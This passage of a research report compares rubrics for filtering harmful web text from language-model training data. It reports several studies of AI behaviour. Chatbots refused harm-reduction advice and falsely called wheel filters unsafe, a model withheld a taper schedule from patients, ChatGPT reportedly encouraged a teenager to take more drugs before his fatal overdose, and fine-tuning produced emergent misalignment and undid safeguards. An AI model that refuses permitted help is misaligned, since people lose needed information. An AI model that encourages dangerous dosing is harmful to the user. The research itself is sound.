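| Reasons and risk factors | 76.8% | 0.569 |
| Framing of suicide | 73.6% | 0.513 |
| Factual, non-speculative information | 68.2% | 0.452 |
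| Sensational language | 73.2% | 0.378 |
| Glamorisation | 75.9% | 0.173 |

The kappas give partial credit when two raters are only one point apart. (The top two are slightly higher than the raw agreement beside them should allow on a three-point scale, perhaps because the two columns treat "not applicable" ratings differently. The same three items lead on raw agreement.)

Raters agreed most on items they could find by looking, such as a method, a photograph or a helpline, and least on tone. Sorensen and colleagues point out that rarity lowers kappa, and few of the articles glamorised suicide (the average score on that item was 1.79 out of 2). But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because raw agreement should be high when nearly every article deserves the same score, and the raters disagreed on about one article in four. This is discouraging for a rubric about framing, which most needs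 to measure something close to glamorisation.

*A machine learning approach to detect potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content* reports better agreement for a coding system for broadcast items, on which two coders reached a mean kappa of 0.87, with no code below 0.62. The coders were members of the research team, and these figures come from the end of developing the codes. A new rater with a printed page of instructions may not reach the same agreement as two people who have worked on the definitions together.

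Sorensen and colleagues also found TEMPOS hard to apply to articles about suicide in general, as opposed to reports of one death. A web corpus contains many such general articles, and many TEMPOS items would be marked "not applicable" for them. The researchers also acknowledge that weighting all ten items equally is a weakness, because some faults are probably more dangerous than others.

An example with the five invented documents about methamphetamine shows how serious that weakness could be. Suppose a developer borrows four criteria from the rules above and scores each from 0 to 2:

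| Criterion | News report | History | Leaflet | Memoir | Production guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids usable detail | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Avoids glamour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Explains the harm | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Directs readers to help | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The memoir and the production guide get the same total, although one needs rewriting and the other probably needs removing. Without changing the recipe, the guide's author could also raise its total to 6, the same as the history's, by adding a paragraph on the drug's dangers and the address of a clinic. One remedy, based on YouTube's limit on exceptions, is to let no other item raise the score of a document that gets 0 for usable detail. The developer would still have to decide what counts as usable, which is especially difficult for the leaflet.

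### Where the rules conflict

An encyclopedia and a health body can give opposite instructions about the same sentence. An encyclopedia's biography of someone who died by suicide will often state the method, while WHO would have a journalist leave it out. Their rules partly overlap, because WHO tolerates a brief mention in general terms and Wikipedia's rule against manuals excludes the details that WHO worries about most. They still disagree about whether to name a method at all, and about well-known locations and quotations from suicide notes. IPSO is between them, since it expects an accurate account of inquest evidence but not every detail the coroner heard.

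If detail is scored on three levels, a developer can at least record the disputed cases separately. Documents that name a method without describing it would all get the middle score, and the developer could decide later whether to keep them. A yes-or-no item would make each rater decide, and raters with a background in journalism might well decide differently from those who edit encyclopedias.

The rules also disagree about repeating false claims. YouTube may allow a video that repeats a false claim about vaccines if a critic in the video corrects it. WHO advises journalists to lead with the facts and leave out the myths where possible, because readers of "myths versus facts" articles tend to remember the myths. That finding is about human memory, so a developer can't infer from it whether a language model trained on a myth and its correction will learn one better than the other. Until someone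 tests that, penalising a document for correcting a myth seems hard to justify.

The rules also differ on whether the author matters. The EU regulation treats it as an important factor if the material comes from a group on the EU's list of terrorist organisations. In an older post, *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content*, YouTube says it enforces its rules consistently regardless of the speaker. Authorship is useful evidence when a developer has it, because a recruiting speech by a listed group may be mild in every sentence, and a rater who doesn't know the source could take it for a political essay. But a historian's archive may contain the same speech. A rater could record the author and publisher when the page names them, and base the framing score on the text.

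### Rules that don't carry over to training

Many of these rules control how many people notice a story. WHO advises editors to keep suicide off the front page, out of headlines and low in the running order, and not to repeat a story without good reason. During pretraining a model processes the whole document, so a method in the ninth paragraph is as available to it as one in the headline. Repetition does matter, but it has to be measured across the corpus. Ofcom's rule covers "programmes taken together" as well as single programmes, and a developer could likewise count near-copies of an admiring article instead of asking a rater to judge each one.

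The rules are also meant to protect readers who may be in danger that day. Imitation is most likely when readers see themselves in the person who died, and the effect fades within weeks. An article of any age poses no such danger to a model, but the trained model may later write for someone who is in crisis or wants to hurt someone. A detail that a few hundred people once read in a local newspaper could then reach anyone who asks the model for it. The case for limiting detail may therefore be stronger in training than in publishing, but the studies of news coverage can't establish that.

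The advice to tell readers where to find help needs some adjustment for a rubric. WHO tells journalists to check regularly that the contact details they print are correct. Nobody does this for a corpus of old web pages, so a model could learn a helpline number that no longer works. A rubric can give credit for encouraging readers to seek help without giving extra credit for a phone number.

Omission may also do more harm in training data than in journalism. A reader loses little when a journalist leaves a method out of a story, but if a developer removes every document that names one, the model may be worse at recognising that a user is describing an overdose. Rathi and Radford's work on medical text, described earlier, gives some reason to expect this, since filtering by subject made their models worse at medicine.

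The exemptions in law and platform rules exist largely to protect freedom of expression, a reason that mostly doesn't apply to filtering training data. A historian whose page fails a training filter can still publish it, and her readers can still find it. The model's later users are the ones affected, because they may get a worse answer about the history of a massacre and have no way of knowing why. They can't appeal, as a YouTube creator or a hosting company can, so a developer who borrows these rules would need another way to find mistakes, such as having people regularly read a sample of what the filter rejected.

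## When does the detail in a document matter more than its framing?

A developer who scores framing and operational detail separately must decide what to do when the scores conflict. For example, a virology paper can be sober and neutral, yet explain something that very few people should know how to do. A leaflet that prevents infections among people who inject drugs can consist almost entirely of instructions.

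There are two ways to settle such cases. On the framing view, a document's score should depend on how it treats its subject, because a model should learn about dangerous subjects from text that explains and criticises them. On the information view, the score should depend on what the document contains, because a neutral scientific paper can teach a dangerous capability as well as a malicious guide can.

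### The case for framing

A model trained to predict text learns how people usually write about a subject as well as the facts. If most of the pages about methamphetamine in a corpus are boasts and advertisements, the model will tend to continue a sentence about the drug in a boastful or promotional tone. A developer can weaken that tendency by adding histories, court reports and clinical advice, without leaving the model unable to give facts about the drug.

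Too little detail can also be a problem, because users will bring up extremism and abuse whatever the corpus contained. A model that has read nothing about how extremist groups recruit teenagers may not notice when a user describes it happening. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) attributes a stronger version of this idea to Maini and colleagues and a second research group, which is that a model sometimes has to understand a harmful behaviour to resist it. Both groups had found that filtering out harmful text sometimes left safety-trained models easier to attack with certain prompts.

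The argument works best for harms that take no expertise. Any model fluent in English can write an insult, so a developer can't remove that ability by removing insults from the corpus. The developer can only make the model less inclined to use it. The argument is much weaker when the harm depends on knowing something difficult.

### The case for information

During pretraining, a model gets the same practice at predicting a series of steps whether the author wrote them for a journal or for a terrorist group. The model may learn more from the journal version, since it is likely to be accurate and complete. Someone who has already decided to build a weapon doesn't need the encouragement that the malicious guide adds.

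Biological weapons are the main worry. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor requests and block some. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can download and retrain the model, so safeguards that depend on the model's behaviour may not last.

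#### What O'Brien and colleagues removed

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether leaving documents about dangerous biology out of a model's training data would prevent the model from learning the subject. As a proxy for the dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with fairly harmless questions on biology related to biological threats.

Their filter has two stages. In the first, a large language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program searched the whole corpus for those terms. Documents with fewer than two matches, about 91% of the total, went straight into the training data. The second stage is a small classifier, trained on 198,184 examples to tell threat-related documents from general biology and other text. It ran only on the flagged documents, so it used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model. This is the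 arrangement suggested earlier for word lists, in which a simple search selects pages for a more careful check.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of general text. They followed this with 50 billion tokens of "annealing", a final phase that gives more weight to instructive and specialised material. They compared a model trained on unfiltered data with models trained under two filters:

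| Filter | Main phase: method and documents removed | Annealing phase: method and documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Word search alone, 8.42% | Word search alone, 9.36% |
| Weak | Word search alone, 8.42% | Word search, then classifier, 4.96% |

In the annealing data, the researchers' classifier cleared almost half of the documents that the word search had flagged. The strong filter therefore removed a lot of text that the classifier would have kept. The researchers chose to over-filter to miss as little as possible.

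#### What the filtered models knew

The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, as intended. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful text, suppressed the knowledge more on these questions. The researchers saw no clear loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

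Filtering did best when the researchers tried to teach the models the removed material. They trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects, for up to 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning it. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions did not change. This would be expected if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

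The test is a weak measure of danger. The researchers stopped training once their models passed 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25% and always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. They excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which helps, but a multiple-choice test of facts still can't show whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. They think getting good training material would be harder, since WMDP's documents and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

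Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from scientific abstracts, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but no defense they tried withstood further training combined with supplied text. This weakness matters less when the information is easy to find, because someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help.

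### Cutting words out of a document

A document filter discards the whole page to remove the dangerous part. Rathi and Radford, whose medical experiment was discussed earlier, tried two ways of filtering individual tokens instead. In loss masking, the model sees the flagged tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

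They measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was less than one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the filtered model after token removal, and about one-thirtieth after document filtering. The gap grew with model size, although 1.8 billion parameters is small by current standards. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects.

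The classifier detected medical content in general, so this didn't test whether token filtering can remove usable detail and keep the discussion. In principle, it could remove the quantities and the order of steps from the methamphetamine production guide and leave the passages on history and health. Recontextualisation instead changes the framing and keeps the information. A developer who worries mainly about capability would want the token filter, provided its classifier could detect dangerous steps, which is harder than detecting medical words.

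### What a disclaimer changes

Suppose someone edits a weapon-building guide so that it opens with a sentence saying the contents are dangerous and illegal, and ends with a paragraph about victims. A rater could reasonably describe the framing as a warning, but the model still trains on every step. It may also learn that such guides usually come with a warning, but that won't help if a user asks for the steps alone.

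Replacing the facts in a technical document, instead of surrounding them with warnings, may not make it harmless. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write false versions of their biology documents, some subtly wrong and some obviously so, and mixed them into the annealing data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on threat-related questions, possibly because even wrong text about biology made the models better at guessing. The result doesn't rule out that better-made rewrites could work.

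### What a model will do and what it can do

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different properties of a model. Framing mainly affects how a model tends to behave, such as whether it praises a drug, insults a user or goes along with a harmful request, while detail affects what it knows how to do. O'Brien and colleagues use this distinction to explain why filtering worked for biology but had disappointed for toxic text. Toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge, so a model can develop them without seeing any particular document. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the corpus, so a filter can keep it out.

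They offer this as a hypothesis but don't test it directly, since they didn't filter the same corpus for both kinds of harm. One result from Rathi and Radford supports it. Refusal training on medical questions generalised better in their token-filtered models than in an unfiltered one, so declining to discuss a subject doesn't always require detailed knowledge of it. But declining a whole subject is easier than telling a worried parent's question about drugs from a dealer's, which requires a good deal of knowledge about both.

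A developer also can't tell from a model's refusal to explain something dangerous whether the model is able to explain it. If someone trains away the refusal, only a model with that ability will become dangerous again.

### Harm reduction as a test

A rule that removes all detailed instructions would suit text about biological weapons but would damage public-health text. According to aidsmap's *Harm reduction*, harm reduction helps prevent overdoses and the spread of HIV and hepatitis. It includes practical advice, such as the tips on safer use that National Harm Reduction Coalition's *Harm Reduction Issues* offers to people who use drugs and those who provide services for them. International AIDS Society's *Harm reduction & HIV* describes programmes that provide sterile needles as life-saving and cost-effective. That judgment is about handing out equipment, so it doesn't show that a web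 page has the same effect, but people need to know how to use the equipment.

The leaflet could also score badly if it is judged by its framing. Harm-reduction writers take drug use as given and avoid scolding their readers, so a rater looking for criticism could mark the leaflet down for not including any.

#### When caution is wrong

In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 12 questions about wheel filters, which remove particles and bacteria from dissolved tablets before someone injects them. They scored the answers out of 60 against material from harm-reduction services. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 87% of the points and ChatGPT-4o got 77%. A version of DeepSeek R1 got 22% and Llama 4 got 18%, and both refused to explain how to use a filter.

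DeepSeek R1 also told users that filters were unsafe and strongly discouraged. Choo and colleagues counted this as harmful misinformation, because filters reduce the risk of serious complications. A rater who judged only the framing would probably have approved of the answer, since it sounds responsible. Gemini and ChatGPT added disclaimers saying that not injecting is safest, but these did no harm because both models still gave useful instructions.

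This was a small study of models from mid-2025. The raters knew which chatbot had written each answer, and the researchers didn't report how well the raters agreed. The scores don't show whether the weaker models lacked the information or withheld it.

#### Withheld or unknown?

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) presents the same clinical problem as a patient's question and as a doctor's consultation to try to separate those explanations. Nine of its 60 scenarios are on harm reduction. In one pair, a patient is running out of a prescribed sedative, can't see a psychiatrist for weeks, and asks how to reduce the dose gradually. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule all five times, though it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule all five times. So the model had the information, and the question's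 framing affected whether it shared it.

Most safety tests score only the harm in what a model says. Gringras also scored, from 0 to 4, the harm done by leaving things out. Across five models, omission scores averaged 0.38 higher for patients than for doctors. The gap was concentrated in advice likely to trigger safety training. Models fully or partly covered 68.9% of these points for patients and 82.0% for doctors, compared with 71.2% and 72.9% for other advice.

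These figures have several limitations. Gringras chose scenarios likely to produce the problem, and the paired questions differed in who was asking but also in wording and some clinical details. Claude Opus 4.6 did the main scoring, which included scoring its own answers. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, the overall gap was 0.22, most of it from Llama 4, and Claude's gap almost disappeared. There is therefore better evidence that models withhold information from patients than there is about which models do it.

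*HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found problems that look more like missing knowledge. It tested 11 models on 2,160 questions based on harm-reduction sources. None reached 90% accuracy on yes-or-no questions about safety, and accuracy on questions with numerical answers was often below 60%. Models usually overstated the risk of combining drugs but sometimes badly understated it. A filter that removed every page giving quantities would probably make such answers worse.

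Most models did better on the yes-or-no questions when the researchers gave them passages from the sources, and the best reached about 95%. The passages also eliminated severe underestimates of the risk from combining drugs, though milder ones became more common. Looking things up can partly make up for gaps in training. This is useful for health advice, but O'Brien and colleagues found it to be a weakness of their biology filter. They suggest that companies running their own models could use it deliberately, by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge.

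#### Where protective detail ends

Practical advice about drugs can also be dangerous. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* describes the case of Sam Nelson, a Californian teenager who asked ChatGPT about drugs over 18 months. The chatbot refused at first. According to logs that his mother shared with the news site SFGate, it later gave him dosing guidance and encouraged him to take more. He died of an overdose in May 2025, hours after discussing the drug combination with the chatbot. One case can't establish how much the answers contributed to his death. It does show that dosing information can explain either where danger begins or how to get a stronger effect, and a rubric should record which.

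A document can have a kind tone and still contain unsafe advice. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a 2026 review, cites an earlier study in which models' answers to real questions about drug use were sometimes incomplete, misleading or potentially unsafe. Brenda Curtis, one of that study's researchers, told Filter that the answers included approval of home detox in situations that require medical supervision. Clinicians had often rated the models' answers as warm and high-quality.

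Drugbot, a chatbot from the British charity Cranstoun and the company Substancy, gives harm-reduction information but avoids discussing how to buy or make drugs. It doesn't independently guide anyone through medical detox, and it directs users to human services when it detects signs of overdose risk. A similar rule for a training corpus might treat detail as protective if it makes an act less dangerous for someone who will do it anyway, without making it easier to harm other people. The second condition is necessary because a guide to building weapons may also contain sound advice on not injuring oneself. Some cases will still be disputed, especially advice that makes drug use safer and, some people will argue, more appealing.

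The consequences of an error also differ by subject. A developer filtering for biological threats may accept many false alarms to catch one dangerous document. Using the same threshold for drug advice would remove thousands of useful pages to catch a few bad ones, so a single cut-off for "operational detail" across all subjects makes little sense.

### Combining the two scores

The table below shows the treatment under each view for each combination of framing and detail. It separates protective from dangerous detail because an information rule would otherwise discard the leaflet. The treatment stays the same across each row under the framing view and down each column under the information view.

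A developer could use both by first applying the information rule to documents with dangerous detail, then using framing to decide which of the remaining documents to rewrite. The information rule comes first because better framing can't fix a document that contains dangerous detail. This order is an inference from the separate studies, and it depends on raters being able to tell protective detail from dangerous detail.

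| Framing | Little usable detail | Protective detail | Dangerous detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns or criticises | Report on an overdose death. Framing view: keep. Information view: keep. | Clinic's leaflet on safer use. Framing view: keep. Information view: keep if accurate. | Condemnation that prints the full method. Framing view: keep. Information view: cut the method or remove the document. |
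| Explains neutrally | History of a drug. Framing view: keep. Information view: keep. | Medical reference page on overdose. Framing view: keep. Information view: keep if accurate. | Production guide or hazardous scientific paper. Framing view: keep, perhaps adding criticism. Information view: cut the method or remove the document. |
| Promotes | Admiring memoir. Framing view: rewrite. Information view: keep. | Enthusiast's post with sound safety advice. Framing view: rewrite and preserve the advice. Information view: keep if accurate. | Extremist weapons manual. Framing view: rewrite. Information view: cut the method or remove the document. |

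## How does a rubric separate discussing a harm from promoting it?

A developer can sort documents by framing only if raters can recognise it, so a rubric has to describe what promotion looks like for each kind of harm. Mendu and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, wrote such descriptions for web pages and tested them. A page gets a separate label for each of five categories of harm: Topical if it discusses the harm, Toxic if it promotes or helps to cause it, and Safe if it has nothing to do with it. These are their contrasts, slightly shortened:

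| Harm | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | Neutral records of extremist activity; criticism of violent ideologies | Promoting racial or ethnic hatred; endorsing terrorism; targeted harassment |
| Ideological harm | Analysis of conspiracy theories; investigations of misinformation | Health disinformation; political radicalisation; pseudoscience |
| Sexual content | Clinical sexual-health resources; education about consent | Graphic sexual exploitation; making non-consensual acts seem normal |
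| Illegal activities | Cybersecurity awareness; policy discussion of drug regulation; ethical-hacking tutorials | Detailed guides to fraud; promotion of darknet markets; methods for exposing people's private details |
| Self-inflicted harm | Recovery programmes; clinical guidelines on eating disorders; addiction rehabilitation | Romanticising suicide methods; pro-anorexia communities; instructions for substance abuse |

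Each contrast comes with example pages. For illegal activities, the Topical example is IBM's introduction to ethical hacking, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The Toxic example is a guide to buying drugs on the dark web. For self-inflicted harm, the Topical example is a reference page from a suicide-prevention association, and the Toxic example is an article on how to vomit quickly and quietly, from a website about soundproofing. That article's title doesn't praise eating disorders, and someone with a stomach bug might want the same advice, so the label seems to depend on what a vulnerable reader could do with the page.

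Drugs fall under two of the five categories. Drug policy and darknet sales belong to illegal activities, while rehabilitation and instructions for substance abuse belong to self-inflicted harm. A rater can label a page under more than one category, but could still call the harm-reduction leaflet either Topical, as a health resource, or Toxic, as instructions for substance abuse. The scheme accepts tutorials on ethical hacking, but it has no equivalent exception for instructions on safer drug use.

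The rubric has no separate category for weapons. A rater could put a bomb manual under illegal activities or under hate and violence, and would probably call it Toxic under either. For less obvious cases, such as a hobbyist's page on making ammunition, the rubric gives the rater no contrast between discussing a harm and promoting it.

The paper also defines Safe in two ways. In the main text, Safe covers only material unrelated to the harms, but a table caption defines it as "educational". By the caption's definition, the history of methamphetamine could be Safe instead of Topical. This matters to a developer who wants to count Topical pages or repeat them more often in training, but not to one who just keeps both classes.

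### Testing the prompt on 491 pages

To apply the labels at scale, Mendu and colleagues wrote a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt's guidelines centre on whether a page discusses a harm or actively promotes it. They got better results by adding a few worked examples and having the model reason before it answered. In an earlier version of the paper, they also say that the model returns its labels in a structured format that other software can read.

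They built the test set in stages. A broader prompt, meant to catch any page even remotely connected to a harm, reduced 1 million random pages from Common Crawl to about 50,000. The researchers sampled these by topic, added some unrelated pages, and ended up with 491. Two in-house experts labelled every page independently, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. The table compares the prompt's Toxic labels with the experts':

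| Harm | Pages the experts called Toxic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Toxic overall | – | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Google's Perspective API had an overall F1 of 0.63 on the same pages. Its precision was 0.80, not far below the prompt's, but it found only 51% of the Toxic pages, partly because it mainly detects hate, sexual content and bias and wasn't built for some of the harms in the test.

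The prompt's overall F1 is higher than its F1 for four of the five harms, probably because a Toxic page labeled with the wrong harm still counts as correct overall. A developer who removes every Toxic page can use the overall figure, but one who wants different thresholds for drugs and hate speech needs the figures for each harm, which are based on few pages. For self-inflicted harm, the scores work out to 10 of 12 Toxic pages found and 7 false alarms, so two or three different decisions would have changed the result noticeably.

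The scores may also be too high. Mendu and colleagues repeatedly revised the prompt to improve its results on this test set, although they mention a separate development set. They tuned the prompt for GPT-4o, and it performed much worse with three other models.

A second test used 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had published with its own labels. The prompt's F1 was 0.80, compared with 0.66 for Perspective and at most 0.70 for the guardrail model Llama Guard 3. The prompt found 91% of the toxic texts, with a precision of 0.72. This is useful independent evidence, but a short text is easier to judge than a long page that quotes one person, criticises another and ends with a list of links.

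### Why reports of violence and hatred cause errors

Mendu and colleagues blame the weak results for hate and violence on what they call reporting pages. These pages report an incident or someone's hateful statement without justifying or promoting it, as in a newspaper article about a politician's racist speech. Under the taxonomy, such an article should be Topical, since the researchers include news about violent events among their examples of Topical text.

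Pages that quote hateful speech are difficult to score because they contain the same sentences as pages that promote hatred. Philosophers distinguish between using a sentence (asserting it oneself) and mentioning it (quoting or reporting someone else's assertion). On a web page, the only sign of the difference may be a phrase such as "he told the crowd", several paragraphs before the worst quotation. News style makes scoring harder because a neutral reporter adds no criticism to help the rater tell the two apart.

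For hate and violence, precision and recall imply roughly 10 false alarms and 17 Toxic pages that the prompt missed. A tendency to mistake reports for promotion would explain the false alarms but not the misses. One possible explanation for the misses is that some pages promote hatred while looking like reports.

Something similar happened with a passage in HAVOC, a test for language models that the researchers built from the same collection of web pages. The passage recounts a German doctor's "findings" that microwave ovens alter DNA and can lead to cancer. It resembles the pseudoscience that the taxonomy calls Toxic, but the prompt labelled it Topical, perhaps because every claim is attributed to the doctor. If a developer made the prompt more lenient towards quotations, it would keep more news reports out of the Toxic category, but also more passages like this one.

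A more specific rubric might help by having the rater list the harmful statements on a page, identify who makes each one, and judge how the writer treats them. For the invented news report about methamphetamine, the rater would attribute the boast to the arrested man and find no endorsement from the reporter. Mendu and colleagues didn't test such instructions, which could still miss writers who promote a view through their choice of quotations.

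### HarmFormer, a small copy of the prompt

To label whole corpora, the researchers trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, to imitate the prompt. They used the prompt to label 3 million pages, 1 million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, another filtered web corpus. They then selected 258,000 of these pages, leaving out most of the Safe ones so that the rarer labels would be better represented. HarmFormer has 149 million parameters and reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. It assigns a separate label of Safe, Topical or Toxic for each of the five harms.

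HarmFormer's overall F1 for Toxic pages was 0.85, measured against the prompt's labels. The prompt's own F1 was 0.83, measured against human experts' labels, so the two scores aren't comparable.

| Harm | F1 of the prompt, against experts | F1 of HarmFormer, against the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.76 |
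| Self-inflicted harm | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Toxic overall | 0.83 | 0.85 |

For self-inflicted harm, HarmFormer's 0.88 means that its labels closely match the prompt's, including the prompt's mistakes. For hate and violence, the prompt's labels often differed from the experts', and HarmFormer's often differed from the prompt's. HarmFormer flagged only 44% of the pages that the prompt had labeled Toxic in that category, and 41% of the pages HarmFormer flagged were ones the prompt had not labeled Toxic. Most of its false alarms were again reporting pages. Mendu and colleagues attribute some of these to the prompt's errors on such pages, which HarmFormer learned from its training labels.

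The OpenAI texts better show how much accuracy the copy loses, because neither system produced their labels. HarmFormer's F1 on these texts was 0.73, against 0.80 for the prompt. It still beat Perspective and Llama Guard 3, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to decide which news about extremism to include in a model's training data.

### How much discussion a subject filter would discard

The labels for the 3 million pages also give an estimate of how common each kind of text is. The last column shows what share of the discarded pages would be Topical if a developer removed every page about a harm, whatever its framing:

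| Corpus | Topical | Toxic | Topical share of pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 3.4% | 4.1% | 45% |
| C4 | 6.8% | 2.1% | 76% |
| FineWeb | 10.6% | 3.9% | 73% |

A filter that removed both classes from FineWeb would discard 14.5% of the pages, including the 10.6% that discuss a harm (Topical) and the 3.9% that promote one. About 73% of the discarded pages would be Topical, or nearly three for each page that promotes a harm.

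The Topical share is larger in the filtered corpora because their quality filters remove many shopping pages and keep more news, health and legal text. A subject filter would therefore wrongly remove a larger share of pages from the corpora that developers train on than from the raw web. C4 still contains Toxic pages despite its list of banned words, and Toxic pages about self-inflicted harm make up a larger share of FineWeb (1.6%) than of Common Crawl (0.9%).

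These percentages depend on the prompt's labels, and the 491-page test gives a rough idea of how much labeling errors could change them. The overall precision and recall imply about 20 false alarms, and the experts had applied about 210 Topical labels. If every false alarm was a Topical page, the prompt mislabels around 9% of Topical pages as Toxic. At that rate, about 1 percentage point of FineWeb's 3.9% would be Topical. The prompt also misses about a fifth of Toxic pages. If it labels all of those Topical, the two errors nearly cancel, leaving the Topical share of removals at about 75%.

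The same calculation is less reassuring about the pages labelled Toxic in FineWeb, since around a quarter of them would be Topical. That is twice the error rate in the test, because the ratio of Topical to Toxic pages is higher in FineWeb than in the test set. Some pages are also counted twice, since a page can be Toxic under one harm and Topical under another.

The figures are least informative about drugs. Extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts make up 91% of the Toxic labels for self-inflicted harm, which leaves at most 9% for instructions on drug use. In the illegal activities category, 47% of the Toxic content was about smuggling, which may include drug smuggling, and 33% was about hacking. The experts found only 33 Toxic pages in the two categories combined, so the test can't show how well the prompt separates an admiring memoir of drug use from a matter-of-fact one.

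### A scale that tells the rater to ignore dark themes

Three labels can't distinguish a page that makes abuse seem ordinary from one that urges readers to commit it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) uses an 11-point scale instead. The researchers were studying emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as subtly harmful medical advice, leads a model to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They wanted to find the kinds of web pages that might have taught models this behaviour.

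They first searched a million web documents for those that strongly activated the internal features linked to the bad behaviour. The results included stories about villains and pages about domination, but also first-person accounts by victims of abuse. So the search found pages with a dark subject regardless of how they treated it, and the researchers used a language model to score what each document promoted. Their prompt warns the rater that the content may be dark or provocative and asks for an objective evaluation "regardless of tone or theme". The misalignment scale runs as follows:

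- 0: neutral or educational, or explicitly condemns the harmful behaviour
- 1–3: mildly problematic framing, or passively treats the behaviour as normal
- 4–6: clearly normalises or advocates the behaviour
- 7–9: strongly promotes manipulation, abuse or dangerous actions
- 10: explicit instruction in severe harm, or advocacy of it

A separate score covers writing quality, so a well-written but harmful page can score high on both quality and harm. Combining the scores would have hidden the documents the researchers were looking for.

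The worked examples in the prompt are less consistent than the scale. A list of warning signs of emotional abuse gets 0, as it should. A woman's account of escaping an abusive relationship gets 2, although she plainly condemns what happened to her. A passage about a man who tells his partner she is crazy for thinking he is controlling, until she starts keeping a journal to remember what really happened, gets 6 for clearly normalising or advocating harm. Many readers would say the journal makes the man's dishonesty clear. A rater who follows this example will penalise novelists who show cruelty without explicitly judging it.

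The scale also supports conflicting scores for the methamphetamine production guide. The guide's neutral tone suggests a 0, but its explicit instructions suggest a 10 if the rater considers making the drug a severe harm. The conflict arises because the scale combines endorsement and operational detail in one score and has no rule for which takes priority.

Vetter and colleagues report no check of these scores against human judgments. They used the scores to find harmful documents for an experiment, not to filter them out. They chose high-scoring documents, added a matching question to each, and fine-tuned models on the resulting pairs. When the answers kept the human-written content, with only web clutter removed, no more than 4.6% of the models' responses to test questions were misaligned, and many responses were incoherent. When a model wrote new questions and answers from the same documents,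 up to 10.8% were misaligned, and far fewer were incoherent. Pairs based on randomly chosen documents had less effect, so content mattered as well as form. The experiment only fine-tuned finished models, so it doesn't show what the documents would do during pretraining.

### Rubrics for historical texts

Old books and newspapers need a rubric that tolerates unfamiliar language. *Toxicity of the Commons* first tried an existing toxicity classifier on public-domain texts, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. The classifier gave the same score, 0.99 out of 1, to a newspaper report of a man who cut his mother's throat and a Bible passage about which foods to eat.

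Their own rubric covers discrimination by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability, along with violence. A text gets a score from 0 to 3 on each of the five dimensions:

| Score | Treatment of bias or violence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions it objectively, without promoting it |
| 1 | Implies biased beliefs or suggests violence indirectly |
| 2 | Clearly expresses biased beliefs, but not very aggressively and without trying to spread them |
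| 3 | Openly promotes hatred or superiority, calls for violence, or presents stereotypes persuasively |

This scale gives its lowest score to objective mention of an idea and ranks other texts by how openly the writer promotes it. Raters also had to ignore slurs and offensive terms, so a history that quotes a slur should get 0, and a polite essay promoting racial superiority should get 3.

Violence was the hardest dimension to score this way. Llama 3.1, which did most of the labelling, flagged almost any description of a violent event. The human examples are inconsistent too. Annotators gave a violence score of 1 to an old newspaper account of a child found lying in a yard, even though they noted that the text did not promote violence and the scale's wording would make it a 0. The definition of violence may be responsible, because it includes "overly graphic descriptions" alongside threats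 and incitement. Raters have to judge both how graphic a passage is and whether it promotes violence, and give one score for both.

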